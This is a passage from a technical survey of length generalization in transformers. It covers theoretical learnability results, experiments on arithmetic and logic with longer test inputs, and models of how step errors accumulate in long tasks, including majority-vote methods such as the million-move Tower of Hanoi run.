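Henry and colleagues analyze the length and the number of examples together, for transformers with fixed precision. They imagine a machine that reads a string and checks whether the trained model still agrees with the true rule. This machine never returns to a state it has left, so it changes state at most some number C of times. A string that ends before the last change may not reveal a disagreement that shows up later.

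If the alphabet has s symbols, a random string of length C may have only an s<sup>−C</sup> chance of getting through all the changes, while a string s times as long gets through them at least half the time. Making the strings s times as long can therefore reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of s<sup>C</sup>/2. With two symbols and C = 20, doubling the length would reduce it by a factor of about 500,000. If the strings are shorter than C, no number of examples gives a guarantee. Once most strings get through all the changes, making them even longer helps little.

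One of their test tasks shows why. The model has to say whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, so almost none of the training examples at that length would have the answer "yes". A random string of 60 letters contains all 15 about 78% of the time.

Henry and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on three families of tasks and tested them on strings five times as long as the training strings. With the same total amount of training text, a few long strings could work much better than many short ones. More complex rules needed both longer and more numerous examples. The theory correctly predicted both results. It was too pessimistic about the effect of model size, which made little difference in the experiments, and its bounds contain constants too large for it to predict actual numbers.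 The advantage of long strings tempers the hope that length generalization will make long training examples unnecessary.

### From ideal learners to trained models

None of these proofs covers gradient descent, which trains real models by making many small adjustments to their weights. The idealized learners fit their data perfectly, and most of them see every string up to some length and search for the simplest rule. Real training uses only a sample of strings and may not reach a perfect fit or the simplest rule. It also lacks the explicit penalty on distant attention that Huang and colleagues use in their theorem, though they argue that the usual random starting weights tend to keep such attention weak.

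*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that a task is easy to learn just because a short RASP program can solve it. A small transformer might come across the solution by chance, but a large one with random starting weights would probably mix many computations chaotically until training found one worth improving. If so, a short RASP program would show that a good solution exists but not that training will find it.

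The theory therefore has to be tested on trained models, and so far its predictions have held up well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Of 17 sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize, they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exist for the other four. The transformers generalized on exactly the 13 that have programs. Results on eight other tasks, including copying and sorting, also matched the theory. Circuit theory does not distinguish the tasks on which the transformers generalized from those on which they failed, since constant-depth circuits can solve all of them.

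Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found an efficient way to decide whether such a set of strings has a C-RASP program and applied it in a larger test of 125 sets. The method can separate sets that look almost the same. For example, the set of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa has a program, but the set built from ab and aabb does not. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols stayed almost perfect up to 500 symbols on the sets with a program. On the others, accuracy usually collapsed soon after the training length.

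However, their procedure favored success. For each set, they chose the model design that did best on the longest test strings, tried up to 1,000 random starting points to get five models that fit the training data perfectly, and plotted the best of the five. The results for sets with a program therefore show that gradient descent can find a general rule, but not that it usually does. The failures on the other sets are more convincing, because even the selected models did not generalize.

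Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues argue that their negative results also apply to gradient descent, since it has less data and searches less thoroughly than the ideal learner. This is right for a guarantee that must cover every rule of a given size, but on a single task gradient descent could still succeed with short examples if it happens to favor the right rule. They also suggest that transformers stop generalizing at some length because the training strings they need are too long to use. That could explain failures on complicated rules, but it doesn't explain failures on majority well, because an ideal learner can identify majority from short strings. If a model trained on majority fails at great lengths, limited precision or the training process is a more likely cause.

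## Training experiments: models taught on short problems and tested on longer ones

In a typical experiment on length generalization, researchers choose a task whose size they can set exactly, such as addition, and write a program that generates random examples. They train a model on examples up to some size n, test it on new examples of every size, and plot accuracy against size. The results up to n are a control. If accuracy is low there, the model has not learned the task, and its failures on larger examples are not evidence about length. If accuracy is near 100% up to n, researchers check whether it stays there on larger examples, declines gradually or drops to zero within a few digits.

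### Early failures

In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021), Nogueira, Jiang and Lin taught addition to T5, a family of language models already trained on ordinary text. They marked each digit with its place value, writing 832 as "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". In this experiment, mentioned earlier, models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters (weights) trained on 15-digit sums, and all scored zero on 20-digit sums.

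Longer training examples helped. After training on up to 50 digits, the largest model solved 98.8% of 60-digit sums, but the 770-million-parameter model solved only 44%, compared with the smaller model's 86%. After training on up to 30 digits, the 770-million-parameter model had only partial success on 60-digit sums, solving between 20% and 50% whether it had seen 100,000 examples or 10 million.

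The mistakes had a pattern, which one 60-digit problem illustrates. A model trained on 30 digits wrote the correct place labels down to 10e38, jumped to 10e27, and then continued correctly to the end. It failed to track its position in the number, which is a different problem from being unable to add two digits.

Anil and colleagues tested whether larger models handle longer problems better. They fine-tuned (trained further) four language models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters on parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. The training strings had 10 to 21 symbols. All four models were almost perfect at those lengths and failed in the same way on longer strings. In another version, every string had 30 symbols and only the number of 1s varied. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 1s were always right in that range and no better than guessing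 outside it. Unfamiliar positions can't explain this failure, because the strings never got longer. The models had apparently learned to count the 1s and recall the answer for each count, which doesn't work for counts missing from the training data.

Fine-tuning the models to write out the parity after each symbol did not solve the problem. On long strings they made mistakes in the first few steps, which they got right on short strings, so they had not learned which part of the input to use at each step. A model with 128 billion parameters did much better without any fine-tuning. Its prompt described parity as a series of coin flips and included a few short worked examples, and the model could continue the pattern for up to 20 flips. However, its training text may have included lists at least that long.

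### Helping a model find its place

Attention matches tokens mainly by their content, so most transformers also have a position encoding, which marks where each token is. The simplest kind learns a separate set of numbers for each position, so a model trained on 40 positions has no useful numbers for the 41st.

Relative encodings use the distance between two tokens instead. Xu et al. (2025), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, explain that these encodings suit addition because the rule for a column stays the same when the numbers shift position. They suit remainders less well when the divisor does not divide the number base or one of its powers. The remainder after dividing by 10 depends only on the last digit, but the remainder after dividing by 7 depends on all of them.

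Longer inputs also contain longer distances between tokens. An encoding named FIRE divides the distance between two tokens by the position of the later one, with both on a logarithmic scale, so the result stays between 0 and 1 however long the text is. Another method assigns the tokens random positions, in increasing order, from a range larger than any test will need. A text of five tokens might have the positions 3, 17, 40, 88 and 95, so the model is trained on high position numbers even when the training texts are short.

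Unfamiliar positions are only part of the problem. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), models trained with randomly shifted positions saw every position used in the test. They did better on longer inputs but still made mistakes.

Researchers can also change how they write the problem. In 999 + 1, the first digit of the answer depends on every column, so a model that writes from left to right must work out all the carries before it starts. If the numbers and the answer are written in reverse, each new digit depends on only two digits and a carry. Nogueira and colleagues found that reversal made longer sums harder, perhaps because their models tended to stop at a familiar length. Later researchers combined reversal with index hints, which label the digits with letters. With the hints alone, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. To fill in column b, the model can find the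 digits to add by looking for the two earlier b's.

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) combined all four methods in a transformer with 25 million parameters. They trained it on numbers of up to 40 digits, and the best of ten runs added 100-digit numbers with over 98% accuracy. Without the hints, no position encoding worked beyond 40 digits, and accuracy fell even within the training range.

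The ten runs used the same examples in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All were perfect on the training lengths, but their accuracy at 100 digits varied widely. Changing the order of the examples also made a large difference. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a design can't generalize, and the best of ten runs does not show how the design usually performs. Training loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data, did not identify the good runs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues similarly argue that scaling laws may predict loss well but do not predict length generalization.

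Leaving aside two runs with almost no correct answers, over 90% of the wrong answers on 100-digit sums had just one wrong digit. The errors were spread fairly evenly along the number and were about as common with carries as without. These models seem to have learned a general method but made occasional mistakes in applying it. Model size mattered little, and a model with 5 million parameters did better at 100 digits than one with 268 million.

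### Copying with small changes

Index hints are specific to tasks like addition. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, looked for a format that would work for any algorithm. They took the idea from the Turing machine, which changes only one symbol on its tape at each step. In a Turing Program, the model writes out the whole state of the work at every step, by copying the previous state with a few small changes. In simplified form, 4324 + 139 looks like this:

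| Still to add | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4324 + 139 | 0 | |
| 432 + 13 | 1 | 3 |
| 43 + 1 | 0 | 63 |
| 4 | 0 | 463 |
| | 0 | 4463 |

A model that can copy text of any length and make these small changes can add numbers of any length. Hou and colleagues therefore chose a position encoding that works well for copying. Part of the model's attention covers only the nearest few tokens, and the rest covers all tokens but receives no position information. This addresses the failure that Anil and colleagues had found, where the model wrote out steps but attended to the wrong tokens.

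After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the model added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. It also multiplied 100-digit numbers by one-digit or three-digit numbers with 97% accuracy. After training on randomly chosen Turing machines with inputs of up to 50 tokens, it could run them on inputs of more than 100 tokens. Results still varied between runs, though less than in earlier work on addition. In the multiplication tests, only one of the two numbers got longer. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes problems that grow in two directions, such as adding more numbers that are also longer, as notoriously difficult.

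### When writing a proof makes things worse

Every written step also lengthens the output, giving the model more chances to make a mistake. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) studied this trade-off in *Boule or Baguette?* using PITA, a set of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combine simple claims with words such as "and", "or" and "implies". The model has to decide whether each statement is true or false. Each statement comes with a proof of the answer in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The researchers trained some models on the proofs and required them to write a proof before answering. They trained other models only on the statements and answers, and had them answer immediately.

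Tong and colleagues define depth as the number of different intermediate states between the statement and the verdict, including dead ends in the search for a proof. They define breadth as the number of different statements of a given size. Statements that differ only in their variable names count as one, so "p implies q" is the same statement as "q implies p", but "p implies p" is a different one.

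They compared four families of statements:

| Family | Content | Shape | Better on longer proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Any statement | Broadest, fairly shallow | Usually models that write proofs |
| Imply | Only "implies" | Broad, fairly shallow | Usually models that write proofs |
| Or | Whether a claim appears in a list joined by "or" | Narrowest | Models that answer directly |
| Pigeonhole | Whether pigeons fit into holes | Deepest, fairly narrow | Models that answer directly |

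The pigeonhole principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two must share a hole. In PITA's harder version, each pigeon can use only some of the holes, and the proofs can be exponentially long.

Open language models from three families were trained on proofs up to the median length for each type of statement, then tested on problems that required longer ones. On the pigeonhole problems, the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote proofs scored up to 50 percentage points below the one that answered directly. This was surprising, because writing out steps should help most when a problem needs many of them.

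The main cause seems to be that the models that wrote proofs often never finished them and so gave no verdict. They made fewer ordinary mistakes than the models that answered directly. But success at answering directly does not show that a model can do the reasoning. There were only two possible answers and a narrow range of statements, so the model may have found some feature that usually goes with true statements. The models that wrote proofs also sometimes reached correct verdicts after invalid proofs.

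Tong and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simpler task, where one-layer transformers had to say whether one symbol led to another in a set of separate chains. They trained the models on pairs of symbols that were close together and tested them on pairs farther apart. As the number of chains B grew, the accuracy of direct answers fell in proportion to 1/B², while models that first listed the whole chain stayed accurate. Longer chains favored direct answers. To learn chains twice as long, a model that answered directly needed twice the width, but one that listed the chain needed four times the width, because the relevant symbol was harder to pick out of a long list.

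The PITA models imitated fixed proofs, so the 50-point gap may not apply to the many newer reasoning models that learn through rewards to write their own reasoning. The gap still shows that a model can fail on a deep problem because it can't manage a long piece of writing, even when writing reduces its other errors.

### Learning about length from other tasks

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Extrapolation by Association* that training on long examples of one task can help a model handle longer inputs in a related task for which it has seen only short examples. Awasthi et al. (2025), in *Length Generalization via Auxiliary Tasks*, likewise used additional tasks to improve results on longer sorting and reversal problems. In both cases, the test problems are longer than any training examples of the same task, but the model may already have practiced locating the relevant parts of long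 inputs.

*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) introduced another method, rule-following fine-tuning, which gives the model the rule in the prompt, usually as a short computer program. The model repeats each instruction before carrying it out and records how the variables change. It does not have to work out the rule from examples, so a failure on longer inputs must have some other cause.

*Beyond Single-Task* (Hu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to 86 tasks, including running code, processing numbers and solving logic problems. After training on many of them, a 32-billion-parameter model needed only a little fine-tuning on a new one. It learned addition from numbers of one to five digits and then solved 95% of 30-digit problems. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model from early 2025, solved 72% without this training.

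Thirty digits is six times the length of the longest addition example from fine-tuning. But according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers* (2025), the first stage of training used other tasks with lengths of up to 15, so the model had already followed procedures half as long as those in the test. The same version reports that many errors came from loops, where models stopped repeating a step too early or kept repeating it until they ran out of space. Practice on other tasks reduced these errors, and it still helped in a test where the rule was in ordinary English instead of code. The practice probably helped at least partly by improving the models' ability to keep track of a repeated procedure.

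### Agents trained on short tasks

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding good results. Long tasks are hard to learn this way, because an agent that starts by acting at random rarely reaches the reward. Training would be much easier if an agent could practice on short tasks and then manage long ones. This ability is called horizon generalization, a term that *On the Importance of Multistability for Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bakija, De Geeter and colleagues, 2026) credits to Myers and colleagues.

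Myers and colleagues (ICLR 2025) connected generalization to longer problems with planning invariance. An agent is planning invariant if it takes the same action toward a distant goal as toward a waypoint on the way. Suppose it can reach anything within 10 steps, and its goal is 20 steps away. It sets off as if it were going to the halfway point, which it can reach, and from there the goal is within range. The same reasoning extends its reach from 20 steps to 40, and so on. This requires the agent to treat goals and waypoints alike at every distance, which good results at short distances do not guarantee.

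Bakija and colleagues studied a different difficulty, remembering something for a long time. Their agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor and must make the correct turn at the other end. The corridor's length does not affect which turn is correct. They trained 90 small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on corridors of one to three steps. These networks learned quickly. About as many of them could solve a 100-step corridor as networks trained on that length. Most of those that failed had solved the short corridors, but in the long one they reached the end and turned at random.

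The networks differed in how they remembered the signal. A memory with only one resting state drifts toward that state whatever the signal was, so the information fades. A memory with two resting states can stay in either one until something moves it, like a light switch. Bakija and colleagues prove that an agent succeeds at every corridor length exactly when the part of its memory that determines the turn differs between the signals and does not change while the agent waits. State space models have a single resting state for any constant input, so they can't meet this condition in the basic corridor task. A longer corridor requires no extra decisions, so the result applies to retaining information and does not extend to long plans.

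### From ten times the training length to any length

A model that succeeds at two or ten times its training length must have learned something that works beyond its examples, but it is harder to tell how much farther it will work. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that the ratio between the longest length solved and the training length varied, even for one design and one task. Models trained on 10-digit sums could not solve longer ones, but those trained on 20 digits could solve sums of up to 25 digits, those trained on 30 reached 45, and those trained on 40 reached 100.

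Models that are equally accurate at their training lengths can also differ greatly on longer inputs. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) compares four small transformers trained on inputs of length 12 or less, all of which had perfect accuracy at those lengths. Three were close to chance accuracy by length 50, while the largest was still perfect at length 1,000, more than 80 times the longest training length.

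Some methods have a length limit that can be calculated without a test. Zhou, Alon and colleagues used 102 different index hints, so their model would run out of hints soon after 100 digits. The Turing Programs model could use only the latest 500 tokens, so a problem with two 250-digit numbers would not fit. Larger settings would raise these limits but not remove them. Small errors also matter more at greater lengths. If a model gets 98% of 100-digit sums right and its errors are independent and equally likely at every digit, it will get only about 13% of 10,000-digit sums right.

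Researchers need a proof as well as tests to conclude that a model works at every length. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer with 280 parameters, given suitable weights, correctly evaluates logical expressions nested to any depth. The model applies the same layer repeatedly, and each pass replaces the most deeply nested brackets with their values, so ((1 or 0) and (not 0)) becomes (1 and 1), and then 1. To find these brackets, the model adds 1 at every opening bracket, subtracts 1 at every closing one, and looks for the highest total. Only a few different expressions can appear inside the innermost brackets, so a small table covers them all. The model stops when there are no brackets left.

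When the model was trained from random weights on expressions with one or two levels of brackets, nine of ten runs succeeded, and the resulting models solved every test problem with 3 to 30 levels. A version with 924 parameters did equally well on arithmetic, and one with 4,416 parameters did so on nested operations such as finding a maximum, with inputs of up to 41,389 tokens. Ordinary transformers that also repeated their layers, given the same training, scored only 50% to 61% on logical expressions with three levels, where guessing gives 50%.

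The small model had much less to learn than the ordinary ones because its designers built in the repetition, the separation of one bracket from another and the rule for stopping. They also restricted the most important weights to a few whole numbers, which keeps small errors from building up. Training only had to find those weights and fill in the table. However, this design limits the model to expressions with complete brackets and does not directly support long addition with carries.

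## Step-counting experiments: how errors add up over a long task

A model that has the right rule can still make a mistake applying it, and a longer task gives it more chances to make one. To measure this, researchers give models tasks made of many easy steps and count the steps they complete before their first mistake. These counts are easier to interpret if we first work out how many steps to expect at different error rates.

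### A constant error rate

Step accuracy is the probability that a model does one step correctly, given that it did all the earlier steps correctly. Suppose step accuracy is p at every step and a single mistake ruins the result. The model then completes two steps correctly with probability p × p, and t steps with probability p<sup>t</sup>. The step horizon is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a stated level, usually 50%. Setting p<sup>t</sup> = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives t = ln 0.5 / ln p.

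| Step accuracy | Steps until success falls to 50% | Steps until success falls to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 |

Making a tenth as many errors makes the horizon ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks understate progress. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score, but it multiplies the horizon by ten. The horizon can keep doubling while step accuracy improves by less each time. For 50% horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, a model needs step accuracies of about 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%.

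The same formula also implies that if p stays fixed at any value below 1, the chance of success approaches zero as the task gets longer.

### Errors that become rarer

As tasks get longer, a model's chance of completing them without error approaches zero unless its errors become rarer as it goes on. Let e<sub>t</sub> be the probability of an error at step t when all earlier steps were correct. The chance of getting n steps right is then (1 − e<sub>1</sub>)(1 − e<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − e<sub>n</sub>). This formula holds even if errors are not independent, because each e<sub>t</sub> is conditional on the earlier steps being correct. If no step is certain to fail, the product stays above some fixed positive number for every n if and only if the error probabilities have a finite sum.

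The product is at most exp(−(e<sub>1</sub> + … + e<sub>n</sub>)), because 1 − e is never more than exp(−e). If the sum grows without limit, this bound falls to zero, and so does the product. If the sum is finite, then from some step on, the remaining error probabilities add up to less than one half. The chance of at least one error in those steps can't exceed that sum, so the model gets through all of them more than half the time.

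Suppose a model's error probability at step t is 1/t², starting from step 2. Since 1 − 1/t² = (t − 1)(t + 1)/t², most of the factors cancel, and the chance of completing n steps without an error is (n + 1)/(2n). This is 62.5% for four steps and 50.5% for a hundred, and it approaches one half as n grows. If the error probability is 1/t instead, the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product is 1/n. This model also becomes more reliable with every step, but its chance of success is 1% for a hundred steps and keeps falling toward zero as the task gets longer.

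### Checking by vote

An ordinary language model has no mechanism that makes it more accurate with each step. However, a system built around the model can check later steps more thoroughly, for example by repeating each step and taking a majority vote. If each attempt is right 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, the vote is wrong 2.8% of the time with three attempts, 0.9% with five, and 0.09% with nine. The error rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

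In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) use a version of voting in which attempts at each step continue until one answer is k votes ahead. If each attempt is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>). With p = 0.9, each extra vote of lead divides the odds of an error by nine. A task with s steps needs an error rate well below 1/s per step, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of s. Going from a million steps to a trillion would mean raising k by six or seven.

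A system that does not know how long its task will be can raise the required lead as it goes. With p = 0.9, a lead of 2 ln t / ln 9 votes, rounded up, keeps the error at step t below 1/t². If the first step is right, the chance of getting every later step right stays above one half, however long the task runs. The required lead at step one million is only 13 votes.

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one and the attempts fail independently. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models correlated errors with a shared failure that makes all voters more error-prone at once. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of misleading every voter into the same wrong answer. Then no number of votes can bring the error rate per step below 1%, and the step horizon is again at most 69.

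### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues measured errors with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Because the prompt supplies the numbers and each turn supplies the word to look up, the model only has to carry out the steps.

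The researchers tested two families of open language models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first word. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, about half the runs would have lasted 69 steps. Larger models lasted longer, although extra knowledge was no help in the task. In separate tests, the models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs, but they had more trouble when they also had to keep a total.

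To find out why accuracy fell during a run, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake did not by itself make later answers count as wrong.

When all the invented answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused part of the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost no such decline. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models that answered without reasoning. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They argue that language models learn to continue a text in a likely way, and a text full of errors is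 likely to continue with more errors.

Self-conditioning makes a model's work less reliable after a mistake, so it matters for tasks that can still succeed after one. It can't shorten the step horizon as defined above, because a run that contains an error has already failed. The horizon depends only on accuracy after a correct history, which the length of the text affects.

Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their developers trained them with rewards for correct results, or possibly because the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they handled each turn more independently. Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the weakness. Asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, because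 they made mistakes while checking or ran out of room in the context window. Showing them only the last few turns helped, but this works only when the task doesn't require older information.

Written reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave them all the words at once and found the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If accuracy per step were constant, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

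Reasoning does not protect a model from every kind of error in its context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check those solutions first. On competition mathematics, most of the open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. With one wrong solution in the prompt, Qwen3-32B fell from 65% to 41% on problems from the 2024 AIME, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about six points on any mathematics set. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not prevent the loss. This probably differs from the running-total result because the wrong solution was to the same problem, so the models could copy part of its method, whereas the wrong answers in the running-total task belonged to earlier steps.

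### Accuracy curves that bend

A constant step accuracy also predicts how success falls as a task gets longer. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at some length should succeed 81% of the time at twice that length and 35% at ten times. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models, without tools. The models had to replace every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add long numbers, or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. In all 19 combinations of model and task analyzed, accuracy stayed high at first and then fell more steeply than a constant error rate allows. It fell to 50% at lengths between 7 and 344.

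The fitted formula gives each step of a task of length N an error rate of β<sub>0</sub>α<sup>N−1</sup>. If α is 1, the error rate per step doesn't depend on the task's length. The fitted values of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. With α = 1.01, a step in a 100-step task goes wrong about 2.7 times as often as the step in a one-step task. Three other formulas with a similar bend fitted about equally well, so the data establish the bend but not the exact formula.

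Hou, Zhou and colleagues conclude that errors at different steps influence each other. That is possible, but independent errors would also produce the same curve if a longer text made every step harder. In the letter task, no letter depends on any other, so a wrong value can't have spread from one position to the next. The researchers also put ten problems in each prompt, so adding ten letters to each problem added a hundred to the prompt.

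If long outputs raise the error rate, splitting the task into shorter pieces should help. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied the quantum strings in parts, the length at which it got half of them right rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less because it often made mistakes when combining the parts.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant error rate does not fit. They suppose that a model uses the right method with slightly wrong internal numbers, and that these small errors add up over the text until the total crosses a threshold and the model writes a wrong symbol. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions an error can take. When q is 2, accuracy at length c is 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, this gives 98% at length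 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200.

The two explanations predict different results for long tasks. In this example, accuracy at length 10,000 would be about one in 10,000. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100 would give about one in 10<sup>20</sup>, and accuracy falls even faster under the formula of Hou, Zhou and colleagues. It approaches zero in every case. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with 200,000 prompts on eight tasks. It mostly fitted well but failed completely in one case, which they attribute to additional effects. They offer the formula as an alternative to the view that reasoning collapses on long puzzles.

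Averaging over many models can make accuracy fall more slowly with length than a constant error rate per step would predict. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models explicit lists of 5 to 95 arithmetic steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. If step accuracy were constant, it would have fallen to about 0.02%. The average probably falls more slowly because it mixes strong models with weak ones and easy lists with hard ones. The weak models fail on shorter lists, and most of the successes on long lists come from the strong ones. The average curve is therefore poor evidence of how errors accumulate in any one model.

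### What goes wrong within a step

One step may involve several operations, some much less reliable than others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records and had it answer without written reasoning. For each record, the model had to write the record's number in the sequence, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

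In 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, the model never miscounted the records. Errors in copying and adding stayed below one in 200 steps, with no clear rise. But the chance of a first mistake about duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. The instructions stayed the same, but the later steps were harder, partly because some duplicates repeated a code from 150 or 300 records earlier, which can't happen near the start of a run. When the gap was only 5 or 40 records, the model did not miss duplicates more often as the run went on. It also began to mistake new codes for old ones, perhaps because it had seen so many.

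The perfect count was easy to disrupt. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. In another test, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's own answers, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct count preceded every later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

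The repeated reminder also prevented every counting error in 20 runs of 200 steps with irrelevant text, while 15 runs without it had errors. A single reminder after the first error worked less well. Of 15 runs that received one, five never recovered the count and four recovered it but lost it again. The reminders came from a program that always had the correct count. Such a program is easy to write for counting, but most tasks have no reliable record of the correct intermediate results.

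### Mistakes that can be undone

In many practical tasks, an agent can repair a mistake and continue. If it repairs nine out of ten errors before they do harm, its horizon is about ten times as long as the p<sup>t</sup> formula predicts. The horizon is still finite if the remaining errors occur at a constant rate.

Whether an agent recovers from an error seems to depend on whether it receives any sign of trouble. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, found that most eventually recovered from errors the software reported. They were worse at remembering details when nothing prompted them. An unnoticed mistake can also cause others. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 agent mistakes. The largest group, 45%, were mistakes in carrying out actions, and only 35% of that group were original mistakes. The rest followed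 from earlier ones. In long data analyses, *LongDS-Bench* (2026) found that the most common error specific to long tasks was a correct step that used a wrong earlier result.

More accurate models can correct a smaller share of their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* cites a comparison of three models that received no outside feedback. GPT-3.5 was 66% accurate and corrected 27% of its errors, while the strongest model was 94% accurate and corrected 17%. The strongest model's errors were probably harder, so the lower rate does not mean that it was worse at correction.

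Recent models also do worse when more stages have to fit together. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes that run through a series of stages. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra scored about four fifths lower on sequences of 13 stages than on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for coding agents, so the decline depends partly on the software around the model. Longer scenes may also be harder in other ways, so these scores do not isolate the effect of accumulated errors.

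### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues combined small steps with voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. A player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, so the shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move as a separate task to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. A program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then put the new position from that answer into the next prompt.

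The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, the chance of getting every move right without voting would be about 10<sup>−456</sup>. If errors were independent, requiring a lead of two votes would raise that chance to about 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%. The actual run finished with no wrong moves.

Splitting the task was as important as voting. Each prompt described only one position, so prompts did not get longer during the run, and in earlier tests the error rate hardly changed with the number of disks. Voting also works best on single moves. If each answer contained several moves, two answers would agree only if every move matched. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per answer.

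The errors were not fully independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model got no position wrong in both. But over the full million, the first two answers were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The program discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which removed some of these shared errors.

On another puzzle, the method failed within 200 moves because the votes shared the same errors. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested single-move prompts with voting on Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of n pieces swap sides by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts with 11 pieces on each side (143 moves), 16% with 12, and none with 13 (195 moves). In a few positions it chose a wrong move more than half the time, so adding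 votes made the wrong move more likely to win.

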